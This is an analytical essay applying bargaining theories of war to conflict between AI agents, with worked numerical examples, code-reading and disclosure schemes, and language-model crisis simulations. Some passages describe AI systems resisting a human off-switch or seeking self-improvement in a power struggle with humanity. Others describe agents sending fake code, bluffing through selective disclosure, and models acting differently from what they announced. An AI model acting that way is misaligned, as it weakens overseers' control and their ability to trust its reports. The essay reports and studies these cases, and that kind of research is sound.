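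In their example, there are six equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 6, and A would win a war in 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. From private information, A knows only that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, and B knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5, so each thinks A has a one-in-three chance of winning. Then both learn that the situation isn't 3. A had already ruled that out, so its estimate stays at one in three. B is left with 2 and 5, so its estimate rises to one in two.

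To extend the example, suppose B honestly tells A its new estimate. A knows that B would think A had no chance if the situation were 6, so A can rule out 6 and raise its estimate to one in two as well, which removes the disagreement. Two AI agents could do this in an instant, but only if B had a reason to be honest. B would be revealing that A is stronger than A had thought, and A could use that to demand more.

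Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, reply that assuming different priors is a useful way to study how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war. Fey and Ramsay have the stronger case for explaining where the disagreement came from. For predicting how long a conflict will last, the source may matter less than how strongly each side holds its view. Two agents built on the same trained model might start with very similar beliefs, but agents that different developers trained on different data might not, and they may be unable to trace their confidence to any particular evidence.

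### How much shared evidence is enough

Enough evidence does end disagreements about strength. Fey and Ramsay note that beliefs in examples like theirs converge once the two sides have learned enough, which takes a finite number of steps if there are finitely many possible situations. Fey similarly proves that in his model, the chance of war falls towards zero as the number of skirmishes grows, whatever the costs of war.

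It can take a great many skirmishes to make war unlikely. In a worked example with a total cost of 0.2 and equal numbers of wins and losses, country 1 needs about 8 skirmishes before the chance of war falls from 80 to 50 per cent, about 160 before it falls to 10 per cent, and about 8,600 before it falls to 1 per cent. Two armies couldn't fight 8,600 skirmishes before deciding whether to go to war, but two programs probing each other's defences might get through that many quickly. A high rate of new evidence could therefore make war less likely here, even though faster inference can't.

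The skirmishes have to be nearly harmless, though. If each one destroyed 0.1 per cent of the prize, 160 of them would destroy about 15 per cent. With the small remaining risk of war, the expected loss would be about 0.165, slightly more than the 0.16 the countries could expect to lose by making the demand without skirmishes.

Both sides also have to reach the same beliefs, which is easier when the evidence is public. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery. Early uncertainty about how well cannon worked fuelled conflict, but later battles reduced conflict by showing everyone what cannon could do. The model by Gibilisco and colleagues suggests that a secret test of the same weapon might have increased conflict.

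Fey's proof needs two further conditions. Country 1 must give the truth some probability at the start, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The truth must also stay the same while country 1 learns it. A cannon changes slowly, but an agent's operators could alter its software in the middle of a dispute, making earlier results poor evidence of its present strength. If such changes left only the last 50 skirmishes informative, and country 1 had won half of them, the chance of war in the worked example would stay at about 20 per cent, however many skirmishes the two sides had fought before.

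## Which conflicts persist however fast the agents learn?

Two agents could run thousands of skirmishes, agree on who would win a war and what it would destroy, and still fight because one can't trust the other to keep a deal. This is the commitment problem, the second of Fearon's explanations for war.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that theories based on information explain long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually have an accurate idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Fearon and Jin have since weakened the argument by showing that doubt about strength can keep a war going for years, but the argument still applies once that doubt has gone.

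### A side that is losing ground

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize that yields 1 a year forever. A would win a war today with probability p, and fighting would reduce its payoff by the equivalent of c a year, so war is worth p − c a year to A. But B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning falls by Δ a year. From next year on, B will give A only what A could then get by fighting.

The most that B can offer A today is the whole of this year's prize. The discount factor δ is the present value of 1 received next year. A's choice then works out as follows:

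- War now is worth (p − c) ÷ (1 − δ).
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ − c) ÷ (1 − δ).
- A accepts peace only if Δ ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − p + c) ÷ δ.

For example, let p = 0.7, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. War is then worth 6 to A, and the limit on Δ is about 0.044. If A's chance of winning will fall from 0.70 to 0.65 within the year, the drop exceeds this limit and A attacks. If war also costs B 0.1, both sides would be better off with any permanent division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 a year than with war, but they fight because B would reopen the division next year.

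Faster talks don't help. The next table keeps A's patience the same and shortens the time between offers.

| Time between offers | Largest yearly fall in its chance of winning that A will tolerate |
|---|---|
| One year | 4.4 percentage points |
| One month | 4.2 percentage points |
| One second | 4.2 percentage points |

With very frequent offers, the limit is ρ(1 − p + c) a year, where ρ is the discount rate. A loses less strength in a shorter round, but B also has less of the prize to hand over before the next round. These two effects cancel, so the limit doesn't depend on the length of a round.

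A is quicker to attack when it is stronger. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it tolerates a fall of only 2.1 points a year, compared with 6.3 points if the odds are even. Even the whole prize is little compensation, because A could take nearly all of it anyway.

These limits assume that B bargains as hard as it can once it is stronger. Powell derives a looser condition by assuming that B promises A as much as it credibly could, which leaves B with just what it could get from a war. A then keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting, and war is unavoidable if power shifts by more than this saving within one round. With the numbers above and a cost to B of 0.1, A would tolerate a fall of 0.20 in its chance of winning if the fall happened overnight, 0.24 if it took a year and 0.48 if it took five. The terms that A expects later therefore matter a great deal, but under either assumption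 more frequent offers don't make A tolerate a larger fall.

### Striking first

A second commitment problem arises when attacking first is an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and fighting loses each side 0.1 of the prize's value, whoever wins. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.6 of the prize. B wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first, so it needs at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. Peace requires the gap between A's two chances of winning, here 0.3, to be no larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.

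Some divisions would still leave both sides better off than war. If each side is equally likely to attack first, A wins with probability 0.55, and both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65. But at least one side would do even better by agreeing to the division and then attacking.

Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept his comparison of this to a large and rapid shift in power. Two agents that reach an agreement in one microsecond face the same danger in the next, so making offers quickly doesn't protect them.

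Machine speed could widen the gap between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first, depending on which part of the fighting it speeds up. In a worked example, A and B have equal forces, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces that survive the first strike. If a surprise attack disables a share z of the victim's forces before it can respond, the gap is z ÷ (2 − z). With combined costs of 0.2, peace is possible only if the gap is at most 0.2, which means z is at most one third.

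| | Forces disabled per hour | Hours before the victim responds | Share disabled (z) | Gap | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 2% | 5 | 10% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Attacks five times as fast | 10% | 5 | 50% | 0.33 | No |
| Attacks and responses five times as fast | 10% | 1 | 10% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Attacks five times as fast, but 70% of forces out of reach | 10% | 5 | 30% | 0.18 | Yes |

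The danger is greatest when software attacks immediately and the defender has to wait for a person to approve the response. The last row illustrates Horowitz's point about second strikes numerically. A large enough protected reserve keeps the peace however fast the attack is. Fast weapons could also reduce the losses involved in winning a war, which leaves less room for a deal. If each side lost only 0.05 by fighting, an attack that disabled more than about 18 per cent of the forces would prevent a deal.

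Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that existing accounts of wars caused by commitment problems don't explain how those wars end, short of one side's destruction. In an earlier version of their model, which Fearon summarises, fighting destroys resources until a successful first strike is no longer worth making. Fearon adds that this result relies on strong assumptions about how war works. If those assumptions hold, AI agents that destroy resources faster would reach peace sooner, but they would still have to do that damage first.

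### When the prize is itself a source of strength

Some prizes make their owner stronger, as the Golan Heights did in 1967 or as computing capacity might for AI agents. Conceding one weakens a side's later position and leads to further demands, so the weaker side might fight rather than concede anything.

Powell describes a model in which Fearon found that the sides never fight if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of small gains, each as large as the other will accept without fighting. War can start only if a concession shifts power sharply, for example because it includes a mountain pass.

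In Fearon's version, any jump in the chance of winning is enough to cause a fight if the sides are patient. Powell shows that this comes from treating the losses from war as a fixed amount, which becomes negligible next to a prize that lasts for ever. If war instead destroys a share d of the prize, fighting is certain only if the jump is at least d ÷ (1 − d), which is 0.25 when a fifth of the prize is destroyed. Two agents could therefore hand over servers one rack at a time without fighting, but might fight over a single key that controls all of them.

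Two sides may also fight because deterring each other indefinitely would be more expensive than a war. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to pay to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost would lead to either war or some form of dictatorship. Suppose two sides split a prize worth 1 equally, and each spends 0.2 a year guarding its half, which leaves it 0.3. A war costs each side 0.1 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole prize, which the winner would no longer need to guard. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer it. Both would do better still if they disarmed and kept 0.5 each, but neither can be sure that the other has disarmed.

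Finally, a leader may prefer war because victory would keep them in office. Suppose a leader's faction gets 80 per cent of the national share while in power and 20 per cent otherwise. The faction has an even chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. If the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the prize, Powell's formula implies that the faction will refuse anything below 93 per cent of the prize. The other country would give up at most 73 per cent, so an AI agent that negotiated faithfully for this leader would end up in the same war.

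### Learning that brings war closer

Information can reveal that no acceptable deal exists. Powell uses Britain in the 1930s as an example. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made a series of concessions to try to satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

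Fearon and Jin cite *Information, Commitment, and War*, a 2011 paper by Scott Wolford, Dan Reiter and Clifford Carrubba, whose model combines the two problems. In it, one state doesn't know whether its adversary's costs of fighting are so low that no deal will be feasible as power shifts. If the state learns from fighting that they are, it has a new reason to continue the war.

Learning sooner can cause a war, as the following example shows. A has the same position as before, so war today is worth 6 to it. Next year, its chance of winning will fall once, by 0.25. After that, A will make the offers, and B will accept any offer that matches its value for war. B's cost of fighting is either 0.30 or 0.05, with equal probability, and A will learn which before next year's offer.

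| B's cost of fighting | What B will require each year | What waiting is worth to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.5 |

While A doesn't know B's cost, waiting is worth about 6.6 on average, which is more than 6, so A doesn't attack. By the time it learns the cost next year, it is too weak to gain from fighting. But if A could learn B's cost today, it would attack whenever the cost was low. Earlier learning raises the chance of war from zero to a half, and on average A gains and B loses. A could learn the cost early through a higher evidence rate, or through faster inference if it already had the evidence.

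### Offers that can be withdrawn

Usually nobody can make governments and rebels honour an accepted offer. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers a government that faces rebels who are either weak or impossible to defeat.

Weak rebels who accept an offer expose themselves to worse terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect. To make accepting worthwhile, the government would have to compensate them in advance for everything they stand to lose. Suppose weak rebels last a year on average and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The first payment would have to equal about 17 years of the rebels' wartime income with monthly offers, or about 19 years with daily offers. Strong rebels would take the same payment and then go back to war, so the government can't use it to tell the two types apart.

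More frequent offers make the problem slightly worse because the government can break the deal sooner. An agent that updated instantly could exploit an admission of weakness as soon as it received one.

A seller of a rented good in the same position sets a low price that every customer will accept. A government that sees a high enough chance that the rebels are weak instead fights on, making only offers that both weak and strong rebels refuse. Eventually the rebels' survival persuades it to offer terms that both will accept. The table applies Fearon's formulas for the length of this fighting to a government that keeps 0.3 a year during the war, rebels that keep 0.5, and a 75 per cent chance that the rebels are weak.

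| Average time needed to defeat weak rebels | Longest possible war | Average fighting per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | No war | None |
| 10 years | 25 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 weeks | 9 months | 3 months |

Wars last longest when a government would need an intermediate amount of time to defeat weak rebels. A government that would need 40 years to defeat even weak rebels settles at once, while one that would need five weeks soon wins or finds out that it can't. AI weapons that cut the time from 40 years to 10 would lead to a long war instead of a settlement. If they cut it to five weeks, the war would be short.

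Near-certainty about the opponent doesn't prevent fighting either. In Fearon's model, a government that knows the rebels are weak makes a small offer, and they accept. But if it is only 99.9 per cent sure, and weak rebels last a year on average, the war is also expected to last about a year, because the remaining doubt gives weak rebels a reason to act as if they were strong. An agent would have to be completely certain to avoid the war, and no finite amount of noisy evidence can make it so.

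Fearon and Jin show that much depends on how the government treats rebels who reveal that they are weak. In the insurgency case, suppose that weak rebels can count on getting 0.033 a year, the most the government would willingly give them, instead of the minimum. In a worked example with very frequent offers, about nine in ten weak rebels then settle almost immediately, while the rest fight for up to 2.7 years without a serious offer from the government. A modest assurance about how a side will use what it learns can therefore prevent far more fighting than faster learning would.

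Real wars fit this account fairly well. Fearon and Jin cite Dan Reiter's study of 22 key decisions in six major interstate wars, which found that leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. Two of the three main reasons Reiter gives are fears that the enemy would break an agreement and that a concession would look weak. The third, that leaders can be patient and hope for better luck, doesn't require a commitment problem.

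The ratchet effect also explains how such wars can end in a settlement. If shifting power were the only problem, learning about the enemy would never bring peace, and the sides would fight until one was defeated or something outside the war made a deal enforceable. Fearon estimates that most wars between states and perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements. He suggests that a third party could help by providing better military analysis where both sides are overconfident, while the ratchet effect and shifting power call for a third party that will guarantee the deal.

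### Would power shift faster between AI agents?

Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a major cause of war between AI systems and humanity. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing capacity. But they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves, with each advance speeding up the next. Goldstein notes that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

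Only relative growth matters between two AI agents, so if both double their capability every few months, neither gains on the other. In a worked example, A's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and equals its share of the two sides' combined capability. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, and assuming B will bargain hard later, A will attack if B's capability relative to A's doubles in less than about three and a half years. That is a demanding limit for software. But capability is hard to translate into military strength, and Goldstein acknowledges that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory.

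Agents from competing developers might also overtake each other with every new release. An agent that is ahead for three months could expect to be behind for the next three. It has little reason to fight if it can't turn its lead into a lasting gain. But if a quick victory would let it keep the prize permanently, each release gives the leading side a reason to attack before the next one.

Goldstein also identifies disputes in which the deal itself would shift power. An AI system might want the right to improve itself, while people want to keep a switch that turns it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would shift some power. But if small steps have small effects, Fearon's result about gradual concessions shows that the sides could make a series of them peacefully. An off-switch is harder to concede gradually because it either works or doesn't.

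Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. A cap between two AI agents would work only if each could check that the other was complying, and the agent closer to a breakthrough would be more tempted to break it.

A last problem in Goldstein's account is how to limit a war that has already begun. He models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. People have relied on obvious limits such as coastlines, borders or the ban on nuclear weapons, and Goldstein fears that AI and humanity would share too few of them.

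Two AI agents may have more in common, and they could quickly exchange an exact list of machines that neither will attack. Fast communication could help more with agreeing on such limits than with a shift in power, because neither side gains by breaking the limits if it expects the other to keep them. But a promise of restraint is only weak evidence of a side's plans, since even a side that plans an unlimited war wants its opponent to hold back.

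### Could AI agents make promises that last?

Software might be able to make commitments that governments can't. An agent could let its opponent read its code and check what it will do. Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before they act. One simple program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two such programs can cooperate safely, because changing one to make it cheat would also make the other stop cooperating.

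Commitments enforced by code could solve some of the problems above. If an agent's code made it warn its opponent and wait an hour before any attack, striking first would bring little advantage. If accepting an offer triggered an automatic transfer of money or computing capacity, the agent that made the offer couldn't withdraw it, and the ratchet effect would be much weaker.

Shifting power requires a longer-lasting promise. Suppose A's chance of winning will fall once, from 0.7 to 0.4, and B will then bargain as hard as it can. With the same costs and discount factor as before, B can prevent a war by giving A the whole prize for six years, but not for five. B still does better than it would by fighting today, but it has to keep giving up the prize long after it has become strong enough to stop. If B is software, it might have to keep the promise through many upgrades, and the people who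 run it could replace it at any time.

A also needs to know that the code it has read is the code B is running, and that no other system controls B's weapons. Reading the code may not be enough to predict what B will do. As Goldstein points out, today's AI systems learn their strategies in training, and their designers have limited insight into how they will pursue a goal. A short program that holds money until both sides have met their obligations is much easier to check than a trained agent that promises to be peaceful. AI agents may therefore first make commitments in disputes over things that software can hold and transfer, such as payments or access to computers. Territory and military forces remain under the control of governments, which can overrule any agent that acts for them.

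The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. An AI agent that could prove it would carry out a threat might likewise rush to commit before its opponent did. If both commit at the same moment to demands that can't both be met, they will fight even though each knows what the other will do. Transparency helps if one agent sees the other's commitment in time to give way, but it also gives agents more reason to commit, since a threat that nobody can see has no effect.

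## Could AI agents learn what they need without fighting?

In the comments on an online forum post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, readers disagreed about whether two very rational AI systems would ever go to war. The post argues that an AI system deciding whether to cooperate with another system faces the same problem as one deciding whether to rewrite itself, because the result of either decision depends on what another agent does.

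One side thought the two systems, A and B, wouldn't fight because they would come to agree on all the facts, including how a war would probably go, and divide the resources accordingly. If B had a hidden advantage, A could bind itself to give B a larger share once B proved it.

The other side objected that B could lose its advantage by showing it to A, and that even mentioning it would give A something to look for. B might also send A fake source code, and a more capable B could produce a better fake. One participant who knew Fearon's work suspected that agents that know too little to settle might also know too little to agree on how to exchange information. The participant outlined a simple bargaining game that could test this, but didn't solve the game. Economists had already worked on much of the question.

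### Why silence can be revealing

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people may reveal what they know simply because they can prove it, which economists call unraveling. Clifton applies the argument to military strength in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a 2022 essay about AI systems with broadly human abilities.

In one example, B's chance of winning a war is 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, all equally likely. B can prove its true chance but can't prove a false one. A gives B a share of the prize equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning.

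1. If B stayed silent whatever its strength, A would estimate 50 per cent. A B with a chance of 60 or 80 per cent therefore does better by proving it.
2. A now knows that a silent B has a chance of 20 or 40 per cent, so its estimate falls to 30. A B with a chance of 40 per cent now does better by proving it too.
3. Only the weakest type still has nothing to gain from a proof, so its silence tells A how weak it is.

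The only delay comes from producing and checking the proofs, so fast agents might finish almost at once. But B must be able to prove its strength easily, and A must know that B can. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B has no means of proof. A silent B might then be strong, and A's estimate of its chance of winning settles at about 43 per cent. A B that could prove its chance is 40 per cent now prefers to stay silent. A B with an 80 per cent chance and no proof gets an offer of 43 per cent, and it will fight unless war is very destructive. AI agents could easily be in this position, since A may not know whether a trained system has any way to prove how well it would fight.

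B must also want A to know the truth. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers cases where the informed side would rather withhold its information, for example because the other side would use it to push the informed side down to the worst terms it would accept. Having hard evidence can then leave the informed side worse off than having none. A weak B is in this position when it gets better terms because A is unsure how strong it is.

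### When the proof exposes a weak point

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a war between A and B that happens even though B could prove its strength. A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. B could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also find out which of two places is its weak point. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from one on the wrong place, so it doesn't try a sneak attack while it has to guess.

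Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B is strong, and let pS and pW be the chances that a strong and a weak B would win. A makes a demand that a strong B will refuse if

q < (pS − pW) ÷ (pS − pW + cA + cB)

In the earlier example of the greedy demand, pS was 0.6, pW was 0.2 and each side's cost was 0.1, so the limit is two thirds. A thought the chance was one half, which is below the limit, so it took the risk.

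To extend that worked example, suppose a successful sneak attack gains A 0.05 and costs B 0.15.

| What B reveals | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50, through war | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Everything, if it is strong | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Everything, but only after A accepts conditions | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

A strong B would rather fight than admit the inspectors. Even if B had no weak point to expose, it would gain nothing by proving its strength if A makes the only offer, because A would offer just what B could get from war. Even a small expense would then be enough to deter B from proving its strength.

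In the last row, A first commits to leaving the weak point alone and giving B 0.05 less than B's chance of winning. Both types of B, and A on average, then do better than if B revealed nothing. A weak B would prefer the strong B's terms, but A grants those only after checking B's type.

If B could prove its strength without showing the weak point, it wouldn't need A to accept conditions about the weak point first. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that AI agents could always do this. The proof may require B to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, and an opponent may be able to use these to learn how to attack B.

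### Letting copies do the inspecting

Unlike governments, AI agents could copy themselves. Clifton suggests that they let the copies inspect each other and receive back only the private information needed for a bargain. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) put the copies in a secure box where they can't act on the outside world. The copies read each other's full code and report what each agent has agreed to do and to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

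The arrangement could stall if each program waited for the other to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program avoids this by disclosing unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it discloses only if the other program discloses and keeps to its side of the plan. An opponent can exploit this slightly. In a worked example with an ε of 1 per cent, their formula gives a maximum gain from cheating of about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

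Agents with these abilities can provably reach any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each side at least what it could secure if the other tried to punish it. But such a peace isn't guaranteed, because the agents still have to settle on one of many acceptable deals, and even with disclosure they may rush into incompatible commitments.

The scheme also requires binding promises, a box that doesn't leak, and code that each side can understand. B must show that the code in the box also controls its behaviour outside. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. They added that agents from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

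### Programs that read each other, and hardware that forgets

Researchers have made some progress on the separate parts. The simplest code-reading program, described in the last section, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls brittle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a more flexible program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs.

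Duclaux and colleagues also let programs see only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. This supports the idea that agents can learn about each other without fighting. However, the programs learn what an opponent will do, while in many wars the important question is how strong the opponent is.

Letting agents read each other's code doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other's code, and found deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

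Other researchers use secure hardware. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) consider an inventor who must describe an idea to sell it but fears that the buyer will steal it. They propose that AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders can't read or alter. The inventor's agent can then disclose the whole idea without risking theft, but should disclose only part of it if the idea is worth more than the hardware can safely protect.

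Letting a buyer's agent see information before a deal depends on the agent forgetting it if there is no deal. A person can't prove they have forgotten something. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a computer could keep a hidden copy, so the arrangement needs technology that prevents this, such as programs that run once and then provably delete their secrets.

Agents also have to recognise that they are in a safe place. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models and 2,000 runs. Each model acted for an inventor and answered a buyer's question about an invention. Another model scored the answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

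| What the seller's agent had been told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and a technical check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models disclose less. A successful one had almost no effect on average, because seven models disclosed more and three less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Peaceful disclosure requires agents to respond to good news, but these models responded reliably only to bad news. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate in a secure zone formed fewer and weaker alliances than those that couldn't.

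The experiment used no secure hardware, and the check results were invented. The models therefore had reason to show some caution, since whoever controls an agent's input can also invent a successful check. Bottazzi and Park also assume that a model discloses more when it believes it is safer, which may not be true of every model.

### How good would the evidence be?

Goldstein gives further reasons why it is hard to predict how an AI system would do in a war. There have been no such wars to learn from, and trained systems may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. These reasons apply to conflicts between two AI agents as well as to conflicts between AI and humanity. His point that humans and AIs may analyse the same data differently applies less well to two AI agents, at least when they are built on the same model.

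Goldstein accepts that the difficulty of measuring strength needn't cause disagreement by itself, since both sides might be equally unsure and reach the same estimate. In the model of secret learning discussed earlier, two equally ignorant sides never fought. But he expects bluffing to have a larger effect when nobody can measure strength well.

B could bluff with real results by choosing which ones to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who promises to run one experiment and can then secretly run more and reveal only some of the results. If the other side is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by hiding some of their results, the sender's evidence is less persuasive than if it could run only the promised experiment.

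Suppose a test attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time for a strong B and 20 per cent for a weak one. One success in a test that A watches triples the odds that B is strong. But if B can run ten tests in private and show A one success, a weak B will have a success to show 89 per cent of the time and a strong B almost always, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.12. Fast software makes this worse, because B can run many more tests before it makes its claim.

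Even a true statement can serve the side that makes it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a simple game in which agent A picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Agent B truthfully reveals how it would respond to one of A's moves, which persuades A to choose that move and raises B's payoff from 2 to 3.

An inspection can also go out of date before it ends. Suppose it takes six hours and B's software changes at random times. If the software changes once a week on average, there is a 96 per cent chance that A will have inspected the current version by the end. If it changes once an hour, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. B could agree to freeze its software, but it couldn't then repair a fault or respond to a third party.

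There may be fewer such changes if, as Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, most AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. An improved AI could threaten the original just as a very capable AI could threaten people, so B might be willing to stay as it is. B's operators could still update it, though, and they may be in a race with A's operators.

The mailing-list post *trade or merge?* suggests that two AIs could build a new one together instead of inspecting each other. The new AI would pursue an agreed mixture of their aims, and each could check it during construction. This seems easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, but both would have to hand over their resources to the new system.

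Clifton warns that agents may not have time for such solutions. An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals, and AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other. Some facts may also be too complicated to prove easily, if the only way to learn how willing an agent is to fight is to run simulations of it that require a lot of computation. Clifton adds that small improvements in disclosure could make conflict worse, although perfect disclosure and commitment would remove the problem.

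### When fast inference is enough

Good evidence could replace a lot of fighting. In the thirteen-battle example, A needed evidence that would multiply the odds that B was strong by nine. B could provide it by passing a single inspection that 90 per cent of strong opponents pass, but only 10 per cent of weak ones. If weak opponents can learn to pass 60 per cent of the time, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A would then need B to pass six independent inspections. Repeating the same inspection wouldn't help if a weak opponent could use the same trick to pass every time.

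Two agents could also simulate a war and abide by the result, as in Clifton's example of a dispute over indivisible territory, but they would still need honest information to put into the simulation.

Fast inference is therefore enough by itself to avoid a fight only when the agents can get credible evidence without combat and can keep to the deal that follows. Two purchasing agents might manage this if a bank can confirm one side's funds and a warehouse can confirm the other's stock. It would be much harder for two cyber systems, A and B, because the best proof that B can disable A's network is the flaw B would use, and A could repair that flaw as soon as it saw the proof. Without a secure way to show the flaw, B may have to attack something to prove its claim, and A then learns only as fast as the attacks happen.

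## What have experiments and machine-speed interactions shown?

The direct evidence on how AI agents learn in a conflict comes from simulated crises, bargaining experiments and one accident in an automated market. The players in the experiments are language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each kind of experiment tests only part of a costly-process model, because the crisis simulations include fighting but hardly any bargaining, and the bargaining experiments include no fighting.

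### Language models as national leaders

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early crisis simulation, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. One model played every country in each game. At each step, a country saw what the others had done and chose from a list of actions that included messages, trade links, troop reductions, cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes. Discover Magazine reports that the models escalated in every scenario, including neutral ones, built up their forces although they could have disarmed, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

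Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from writing on international relations, which pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how countries avoid them. The study's scores measure how far each country escalated, but not whether it had learned anything about its opponents.

Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that studies of this kind have mostly used single decisions or very simple payoffs, which leave little room for learning. He cites a study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and distinguished little between different kinds of opponent.

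In Payne's own simulation, which lasts longer, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. They acted as leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 steps of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear steps. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

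Before acting, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action and announced its own intended action, which it was free not to take.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached level 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
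| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error of its forecasts, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The forecast errors are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Fifty points cover five steps in a conventional war, but often less than one step in a nuclear war.

### Did the models learn about each other?

The models clearly used their opponents' past behaviour. After GPT-5.2 had twice made nuclear threats without acting on them, Claude described it as a systematic bluffer. But the models also missed some patterns. In the middle of the scale, 70 per cent of Claude's actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adjust, even though they could see its announcements and actions for the last five turns.

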